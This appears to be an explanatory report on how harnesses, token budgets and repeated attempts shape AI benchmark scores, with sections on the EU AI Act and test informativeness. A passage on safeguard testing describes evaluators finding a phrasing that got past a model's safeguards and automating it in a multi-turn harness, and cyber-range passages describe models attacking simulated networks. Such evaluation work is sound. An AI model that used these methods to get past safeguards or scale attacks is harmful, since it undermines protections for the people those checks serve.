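Another reason to test a model with as little added to it as possible, or in many different setups, is that its weights can end up in products its developer never planned. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant should test the product it will use, with its tools and filters in place. But a score for one product is weak evidence about what other people could build with published weights.

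### A calculator, an answer sheet and an expert

A tester can't always find out which part of a system has an ability by removing parts and comparing scores. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 word problems that involve large numbers, and 90 when it has a calculator. (The numbers in this example and the next two are invented.) The score drops from 90 to 20 without the calculator, and to zero without the model, because a calculator can't read a word problem. Both parts are needed to score 90, so removing each in turn doesn't show which one has the ability.

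Naming the exact ability is more informative. The calculator can multiply, and the model can work out which numbers to multiply. Solving the word problems takes both, so the ability to solve them belongs to the system. Swapping parts supports this. Replacing the calculator with another brand should leave the score at 90, while replacing the model with one that often picks the wrong operation would lower it.

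A tester could replace the calculator with a table of the test's answers. The model would then score 100 with the table and 20 without it. The table alone would solve nothing, because something has to match each question to its entry. Removing parts therefore gives much the same pattern as before, although the system with the calculator can solve word problems and the system with the table only looks up answers. As with a model that has memorised its sums, the tester can distinguish the two systems by changing the numbers in the questions. The score should stay near 90 with the calculator but drop to about 20 with the table.

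When an expert corrects the model, the score is harder to interpret because she may be able to do the whole task herself. Suppose the model solves 40 coding tasks alone and 95 with her help. If she also solves 95 without the model, it may have saved her time but it added nothing to the score. If she solves only 80 without it, the pair solves more than either does alone. Replacing her with a novice who approves every answer would bring the score back to 40. The 95 is therefore evidence of what experts can do with the model, but tells us little about novices.

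A transcript shows what the expert contributed. If she suggests trying a list with an even number of entries, the model still has to find and fix the fault, but if she rewrites the last line, she has fixed it herself. Even very brief feedback can account for most of a model's score. A model that guesses on questions with four options gets about 25% right. If the expert says "wrong" after each incorrect guess and the model never repeats one, it will reach 100% within four attempts per question without knowing any of the answers.

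Removing a part can also make that part look less important than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the dates of famous battles and also has a search tool. Without the tool, it answers from memory. If the tester keeps the tool but swaps in a model that never learned the dates, the new model looks them up. The score stays the same in both cases, so a tester who made only these two changes might conclude that neither memory nor search matters. Also, if the prompt still tells the model to use a tool that has been removed, the model may waste some of its limited tokens or steps trying to call it, and the outdated prompt will cause some of the drop in the score.

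Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built software around a small language model to find nine flaws that they had planted in a short program. The full system found all nine. When they switched off the hand-made parts, the model's own inputs triggered none of the flaws, and the model identified the right line of code for two.

Riegler and colleagues' count of the flaws each part of the system found is stronger evidence than the drop itself. Conventional components, such as ready-made test inputs, found seven of the nine flaws. The model was credited with only one, which another part of the system had already found. The full score of nine also partly reflects tuning, since Riegler and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted the system against the same nine flaws. They acknowledge this and warn against treating the score as an estimate of what the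 system would find elsewhere.

### Two models in two harnesses

Even when every part of the system is legitimate, it may be impossible to split a score into separate contributions from the model and the harness. Suppose a tester runs models A and B on 100 coding tasks in two harnesses. Harness X asks for a single answer, and harness Y lets the model run its code and read the error messages. The scores in this example are invented.

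| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Model B is ahead by 10 in harness X, but model A is ahead by 10 in harness Y, so which model is better at coding depends on the harness. Perhaps B writes better first drafts and A is better at using error messages.

If each score were the sum of a fixed amount for the model and a fixed amount for the harness, the gap between the models would be the same in both harnesses. Writing *a* and *b* for the models' amounts and *x* and *y* for those of the harnesses, the scores require

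$$(a+x)-(b+x) = a-b = 40-50 = -10$$

$$(a+y)-(b+y) = a-b = 70-60 = +10$$

No numbers satisfy both lines. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing the model depends on the harness.

If both harnesses get equal weight, both models average 55, which hides the 10-point difference between them in each harness. Other weights can put either model ahead. If three quarters of users have harness Y, A averages 62.5 and B 57.5, but if three quarters have harness X, A averages 47.5 and B 52.5.

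The share of A's 70 in harness Y that is due to the model depends on how the credit is split. Suppose A solves 20 tasks with no harness, and harness Y solves none without a model. A gets credit for 20 tasks if the model is counted first and for all 70 if the harness is counted first, with any remaining credit going to the harness. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives A a share of 45. The same calculation for harness X gives (20 + 40) / 2 = 30. The model's share therefore depends on both the harness and the decision to average the two orders.

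The table does support some narrower claims. Model B is the better choice for a company that can only use harness X. Moving from X to Y raises A's score by 30 points and B's by only 10. If the harness counts as a background condition, the best conditions are the relevant ones under Harding and Sharadin's definition, and A has the higher score so far. A third harness in which B scores 80 would reverse that ranking.

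### Rules for models and rules for systems

The distinction between a model and a system has legal consequences in the European Union. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, describes AI systems and general-purpose AI models as separate objects of regulation. The Act sorts systems into tiers by risk. General-purpose models have their own chapter, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that this chapter doesn't cover systems, even those based on such models.

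The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. Article 3 contains 68 definitions, but none of "AI model" by itself. Recital 97, one of the legislators' explanatory paragraphs in *AI Act Documents*, partly fills this gap by stating that models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

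On this wording, a finished chatbot is a system but the bare network is not. Article 3 leaves it unclear where a tokenizer or a system prompt belongs. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced most official definitions of AI models and systems back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They found that its 2024 memorandum describes a model in five ways, including as one component of a system and as any function from inputs to outputs. They propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, which would put the legal line between model and system close to the bare network. A system would be the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs.

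A clearer line would not solve a problem with how the law treats capability. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act's notion of systemic risk depends on them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the best earlier model scored 65 on the 100 coding tasks. Model A would score below 65 in harness X and above it in harness Y. The definition attributes the capability to the model without specifying a harness, so whoever runs the test has to choose one, and that choice could decide whether the model meets the definition.

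The next difficulty is who has to test the assembled system. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply. But one company may develop the model and another build the harness. If the second company supplies the resulting system, it is a "downstream provider", whose duties Riegler and colleagues describe as comparatively light and mostly about information. They also cite Commission guidance from July 2025 that treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a harness uses no training compute, so a company that raised model A's score from 40 to 70 with a better harness would not become a model provider, even if Harding and Sharadin would say that it had created a new model.

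Riegler and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly cover the person who assembles a harness. If that person uses the harness only internally and never puts it on the market, the duties of a system provider may not apply. But those duties might still apply, because Article 3 counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, as long as the use is the intended one. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge this objection and call the coverage contested. Even a harness builder who counts as a provider may have few obligations if the system falls into a low-risk tier.

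Rules for systems can cover parts that rules for models would miss. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, prohibits certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to its recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The same image model could therefore be lawful in a product with effective filters and unlawful in a product without them.

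Disputes over existing products show why the boundary between a model and the product built on it matters. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of the AlienChat application were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model's developer, because components of the application had drawn out the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but the personal data may already have been embedded in the model's weights.

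A rule that covers only models will miss abilities that appear when someone else adds a harness, while one limited to systems may come too late if anyone can already download the weights. Riegler and colleagues propose dividing the work. The model's provider would publish its results as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Whoever controls the assembled system and can foresee its behavior would have to assess that system. In the example, the developer of model A would report 40 in harness X, and the company that built harness Y would have to rerun the tasks before relying on that figure.

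## How harnesses and budgets change the result

In the invented example, harness Y raised model A's score from 40 to 70 by letting the model run its code and read the error messages. Real harnesses do much more, and their measured effects vary widely. On one set of puzzle games, changing the harness raised a model's best score from 63% to almost 100%, while several careful comparisons on coding tasks found differences too small to distinguish from chance.

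### Inside a harness

A harness calls the model repeatedly in a control loop. After each reply, the harness carries out any action the reply specifies, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In the simplest common design, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Other designs divide the work, for example by having one call write a plan and later calls carry it out, or by adding a reviewer that can send a step back to be redone. A reviewer may catch an error that would have spoiled the answer, but a bad plan can misdirect every step that follows it.

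A harness's tools determine which actions a model can take. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared three harnesses. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and kills any command after 30 seconds, so a model must run a one-minute test suite in the background. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. But they gave the models a different version of the program Node from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a software module with the wrong version and the grader crashed, which counted as a failure.

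When a harness has to shorten the record of a long run, it can truncate the record by dropping the oldest messages, or compact it by replacing earlier material with a shorter version meant to keep what matters for the task. Truncation may delete an observation the model needs later. Some harnesses also discard the reasoning trace after each action, so the model can see its past actions but not its reasons for them.

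If a web page fails to load, the harness can retry the request so that an accident doesn't end the run. It can also retry the whole task, which raises the score if there is a way to pick out the successful attempt.

A stopping rule ends a run when the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a cap on turns, tokens or time. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes, and 78 of the 642 runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit. Of those, 65 still passed, because the grader marked whatever code existed at the deadline. A harness that required the model to submit its work explicitly might have recorded all 78 as failures.

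### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest case of a harness limiting a model's performance comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by making moves, and their score depends on how many moves they need compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although it had beaten commercial video games in other harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction instead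 of truncation, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to reinterpret the game at each move.

In that test, a developer ran its own model on the public games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested both approaches itself on games it doesn't publish. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newer flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

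| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
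| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness and come from different effort settings. When effort is equal, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so extra spending doesn't explain its higher scores.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If "none" means that the model produced no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so the gain at that setting must have come from how it kept the rest of the record. Losing earlier observations would then be at least as damaging as losing earlier reasoning. This is an inference from one row, though, and ARC Prize did not test the two features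 separately.

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under one suitable set of conditions is enough, so the adapter result is the one that bears on whether the model can play these games. ARC Prize keeps both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, with which ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. It seems relevant that the human players in the comparison could remember their thoughts between moves.

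Comparing two models' scores is misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The newer model is still far ahead, but about 37 points of the advertised difference came from the harness.

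### Small differences on coding tasks

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller effects. They ran two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work, in three open-source harnesses, for 300 runs in total. The task instructions and the 15-minute limit per run stayed the same, and the general prompts were nearly identical, but each harness kept its own tools and its own way of managing the record.

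| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

The choice of harness changed either model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose per solved task. Vats and Golev conclude that the harness mainly affects cost.

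With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference that would matter to a buyer. A separate breakdown of the same runs lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the gap 10 points.

The 40-fold difference in tokens may come partly from how the harnesses count them. Goose solved 24 of the 50 tasks with Qwen, so 28,142 tokens per solved task is about 13,500 per run. With an average of 18 turns per run, Goose used only 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness normally sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, and 750 tokens seems too few for that. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently but consider the ratio sound because it uses totals. If Goose's total leaves out text it sent repeatedly, the real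 gap is smaller.

Dan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison and found a smaller difference in token use. They tested three models with published weights on all 642 tasks in each of three harnesses. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three. Neither model's success rate changed by more than 1.7 points between harnesses. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation from one run to another.

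The third model, Inkling, was the exception. It solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi.

The same pattern of similar scores but different resource use also appears outside coding. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking work, used the same three harnesses as Vats and Golev with two other models. The harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on completion time, and no harness was best for both models.

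### A larger effect on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered his predictions, then tested five models in three harnesses on 139 of the questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was plain ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan and then carry it out. All five models ran with reasoning switched off.

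Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses. At the harder of the two levels, it answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. At this level, the strongest of the three Anthropic models depended most on the harness, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend on it less. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by only 6 points.

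The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate. An error in Anthropic's web-fetching service ended many of Opus's attempts, mostly in the two harnesses with planning, and Starace left those attempts out. If he counts them as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The true effect should lie between these figures, depending on how many of the lost attempts would have succeeded. The lost attempts may have been harder than average, since they involved pages that the service couldn't retrieve.

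ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and an editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools. The other two harnesses, which both included planning, had identical tools and helped Opus about equally, so its results don't establish whether the planning or the tools made the difference. Results for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 are cleaner evidence that the loop matters. At the easier level, it scored 22.6% when it had to write a full plan first, clearly below its score when it had the same tools but used the planner, actor and rater.

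### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, one harness lacked a memory of what the player had already learned, which the games require. The coding harnesses all let the model run commands and see the results, so they differ mostly in convenience. A study will tend to find small effects if it compares several well-built harnesses, but it will find a large one if it includes a harness that lacks a crucial part.

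A harness also can't add much to a score that is already near the maximum, and most of the scores in Dan and colleagues' comparison were above 95%. They also selected 51 hard tasks, of which Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode but only 21 in Pi. The other two models still varied by at most four tasks between harnesses, so high starting scores only partly explain the small differences.

Older comparisons often found larger effects on coding benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and thinks weaker models are affected most. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published results for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% in one harness to 38.8% in another. It found that harnesses with more features did not reliably do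 better, and that a few well-designed tools could be nearly as good. Results from different publications are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison because other settings may have changed along with the harness.

In small samples, chance variation can look like a harness effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 customer-service tasks and changed only the harness. The largest change was in GPT-4o's score, which fell from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers repeated one of the other tests without changing anything, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, or half the size of GPT-4o's drop.

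Figures that begin with "up to" can overstate how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. That is the most extreme of many cases, and a typical change of harness is likely to have a much smaller effect. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst harnesses also can't be negative, so chance variation will produce some gap even if the harnesses are equally good.

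An average can also hide an effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on that leaderboard. It estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model, though neither clearly mattered more for overall scores. Two harnesses can solve different tasks and still get the same total. Vats and Golev found a hint of this on tasks that required writing a program from scratch, where OpenHands-SDK solved 69% and the other two harnesses 38%, although each figure comes from only 16 runs.

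### Larger token budgets

The harness determines how a system uses its tokens, and the budget limits how many it can use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models on attacking two simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. The attack on a company's network had 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system had seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau.

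They found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about the same amount, *b*. Suppose a model completes 10 steps on average with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million (the figures are invented). If the trend continued, the model would complete 22 with a billion. The trend must end by 32 steps, but the data don't show whether or where it would end sooner.

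*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports five separate runs of the company attack, each using a ReAct agent with standard hacking tools, compaction and up to 100 million tokens. Five runs give only a rough average, so the exact figure of 59% matters less than the continued rise in scores. An attacker could get the same improvement without any special skill by paying for more tokens.

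Larger token budgets also help with shorter tasks. About 8% of AISI's narrower cyber tasks were solved only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some required up to 50 million. On public software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25%.

AISI also found that newer models keep improving at large budgets while older ones gain less. A small fixed budget would therefore understate the newer models' capabilities more and make progress look slower than it is. Token caps still help measure trends, though they hide some of what the models can do. AISI estimates the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, success rates without the cap would be too high for AISI to calculate these estimates reliably.

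### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

A tester can also spend a budget on several attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Hence

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, because 0.95<sup>20</sup> is about 0.36. It needs 59 attempts to reach a 95% chance.

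Someone who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will need 1/*p* attempts on average. If an attempt costs *c* on average, then

$$\text{expected cost per solve} = \frac{c}{p}$$

If each attempt costs $2 and 5% of attempts succeed, each success costs $40 on average. The cost per success is often more informative than the success rate. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report it, since a low success rate may still matter if an attacker can afford repeated attempts.

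The average cost per attempt has to include failed runs, which tend to be more expensive. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. If a successful run costs $2 and a failed run costs $4, then at a 5% success rate the average attempt costs $3.90, and getting one success costs $78 on average. A tester who looked only at the price of successful runs would have estimated $40.

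A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per correct answer. At GAIA's easier level, Starace found that a correct answer cost $0.44 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ReAct and $0.24 from Opus. Sonnet's tokens are cheaper, but it used more of them and was right less often. At the harder level, the cost of a correct answer ranged from $0.23 to $1.20 across combinations of model and harness.

The formula for repeated attempts applies to a single task with a fixed chance of success. Using it with an average success rate over many tasks always overstates the benefit of more attempts, unless all the tasks are equally difficult. In the invented example of 100 coding tasks, the model with tools passed 45 on one attempt and 60 when it had ten. If every task had a 45% chance, ten attempts would have solved nearly all 100. The much smaller gain implies that the model solves some tasks almost every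 time and others almost never.

Attempts at the same task can also depend on one another. At a temperature of zero, the second attempt may repeat the first. If a service is down, every attempt during the outage will fail for the same reason. In a cyberattack, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lock an account, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. A harness that carries notes from one attempt to the next can make later attempts more likely to succeed.

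If a task is long, many short attempts can't replace one long attempt. With 100 million tokens, a tester could allow ten attempts of 10 million each. If each has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 40% of the time. But if the task takes at least 15 million tokens, all ten will fail, while a single attempt with the full budget might succeed. The tasks that models in AISI's tests solved only after 10 million tokens are of this kind, at least with the harness AISI used.

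Keeping the best of several attempts can make harnesses look more alike. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on AI research tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in OpenCode. A model's score differed between harnesses by at most 0.035 when the best of three attempts counted, and by up to 0.055 when the three were averaged. A harness that often wastes an attempt therefore does little harm if a user can make three attempts and keep the best, but it matters if they get only one.

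### The harness each claim needs

Whether a harness is suitable depends on what the tester wants to conclude. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim.

For a claim about capability under strong elicitation, such as "this system can complete attacks of this type", OpenAI recommends testing with the strongest credible set-up, including the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, so a test without it would have understated what the model can do. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the tester should report it as a lower bound.

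A claim such as "system A outperforms system B" needs a controlled comparison, with the same tasks, scoring and budget for both systems. Both should also run in the same harness, or in a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR uses a small set of reusable harnesses, and it retested models when it changed its testing software.

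The third kind of claim is that a system's safeguards withstand attack. Evaluators testing this claim play the attacker, and their harness should be as strong as those the safeguards are meant to stop. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way of phrasing requests that got past the safeguards. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the phrasing automatically and kept it in place over many turns. A test with single prompts would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple requests. OpenAI also warns that a test with far more resources than any likely attacker has would exaggerate the danger.

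### One shared harness or the best one for each system

The main argument for a shared harness is that when two models run in different ones, the gap between their scores may reflect the harnesses rather than the models. Testers also rarely put equal effort into every model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting harnesses for two models and much less on the others. Epoch AI adds that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. That would raise the score without improving performance on other work.

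But a shared harness can favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that deletes it puts them in a situation they were not trained for. The points they lose as a result are weak evidence of how they would perform in a product. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor of Dan and colleagues' benchmark, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The first figure is of little use to a buyer who intends to use Claude Code.

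Using a harness made by one of the competitors can bias a comparison. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness because it is open source. *Beyond Final Scores* used Claude Code as its shared harness, and both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code averaged slightly higher scores in their developers' own harnesses. The differences were too small to change the ranking, so the bias was mild in that case. OpenCode, which belongs to none of the three developers, also gave both models higher averages than Claude Code did.

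For a claim about models in general, the best remedy is to test all of them in several harnesses. Hardy and colleagues show why adding more tasks is not enough. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking in the test perfectly matches lasting differences between the models. Even with infinitely many tasks, reliability can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

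Here σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance due to particular models suiting particular harnesses, and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of harnesses. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.86 with six.

On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, with each model fixed to its harness, were far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The estimates for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but the difference between the two kinds of ranking is large. A leaderboard can therefore help people decide which product to buy even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

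The case for using the best harness is much stronger when the claim is about danger. An attacker won't use a weak harness to keep a comparison fair, so the tester shouldn't either. But testers can't know which harness is best until they have tried others. Starace suggests running at least one alternative, which takes little effort and shows whether the first score depended heavily on the harness.

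ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score and label each with its harness. Few researchers report their conditions so fully. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from the model or from an easily changed setting.

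## How much a score says about capability

Even when a tester reports every setting of a test, the score may barely distinguish a strong model from a weak one. In information theory, the bit is the unit for how much a result reveals.

### Bits per test item

Suppose a tester has the weights of two models but has lost the labels. One model is good at coding and the other is poor (the models and their pass rates are invented). She picks one at random, so her uncertainty about which one she has is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. She then runs it on one coding task. The mutual information between the model *M* and the result *X* is the average amount by which the result reduces her uncertainty:

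$$I(M;X) = H(M) - H(M\mid X) = \sum_{m,x} p(m,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(m,x)}{p(m)\,p(x)}$$

*H*(*M*) is her uncertainty before the test, and *H*(*M*|*X*) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. If both models pass equally often, the fraction is 1 for every combination, so its logarithm is zero and the result carries no information.

Suppose the good model passes the task 90% of the time and the poor one 20%. After a pass, the chance that she has the good model is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or 82%, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. After a failure, the chance that she has the poor one is 89%, which leaves 0.50 bits. Passes happen 55% of the time, so the average uncertainty left is 0.60 bits, and the result gives her about 0.40 bits of information.

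If the task is nearly solved, and the two models pass it 99% and 97% of the time, a pass raises her confidence that the model is the good one from 50% to only 50.5%. A failure is more informative because it makes the poor model three times as likely as the good one, but only 2% of runs fail. On average, a result gives her about 0.004 bits of information. She would need more than 100 such tasks to learn as much as she did from the first task.

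These figures are specific to one pair of models. The nearly solved task might separate either of them well from a much weaker third model. The figures also measure only how well a result identifies the model, so the result still carries 0.40 bits if the good model passes because it has memorised the answer.

A score can't carry more information about the model than the transcript it comes from. If *T* is the transcript and *S* is a score computed from it, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

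$$I(M;S) \le I(M;T)$$

If a model that copied the expected results and a model that wrote the code itself both get a score of 1, nobody can tell them apart from their scores alone.

The inequality holds only if the score depends on the model through the transcript alone. Hidden test lists meet this condition because they are the same for every model. A grader who knows which company built the model does not meet it, because that knowledge could affect her marks. The inequality also does not guarantee that anyone can extract the information a transcript contains.

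*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) turns the data processing inequality into a requirement for graders: rewriting an answer without adding information about the task should not raise its expected score. A grader that rewards padding fails this requirement. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same inequality inside the model, where information about the right answer cannot increase as it passes from the question through the internal encoding to the output. A model's internal states may therefore hold evidence that its outputs lack.

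### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A real tester has many models and doesn't know their pass rates in advance. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, estimates them from a table of which models passed which items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use its common two-parameter form:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

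*P* is the probability that a model passes an item, and θ is the model's ability. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply *P* rises with θ around *b*.

The information that the item provides about a model's ability is

$$I(\theta) = a^2P(1-P)$$

Fisher information measures how precisely results determine a number, and its unit is not the bit. An item provides the most information when the model has an even chance of passing it. With a discrimination of 1, an item provides 0.25 at even odds and about 0.02 when the model passes either 98% or 2% of the time, so almost trivial and almost impossible items are equally uninformative.

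The information in a test is the sum of the information in its items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of that sum. For 100 items that a model has an even chance of passing, the standard error is 0.2, on a scale where the abilities of different models typically vary by about 1. For 100 items that the model nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, it is 0.7. The first test can reliably distinguish two models that are one unit apart, but the second can't.

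The nearly solved task in the earlier example is too easy, and success on it also depends only weakly on the ability that separates the two models. If the first task has a discrimination of 1, its pass rates imply that the models are about 3.6 units apart. The good model passes the nearly solved task 99% of the time, so if that task also had a discrimination of 1, the poor model would pass it only 73% of the time. The poor model actually passes it 97% of the time, which implies a discrimination of about 0.3.

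No fixed set of test items suits every model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in which the most informative items shifted from very easy to very hard as the model improved. The researchers then chose each item to match the current estimate of a model's ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, this gave steadier and more valid results than a random sample with fifty times as many items.

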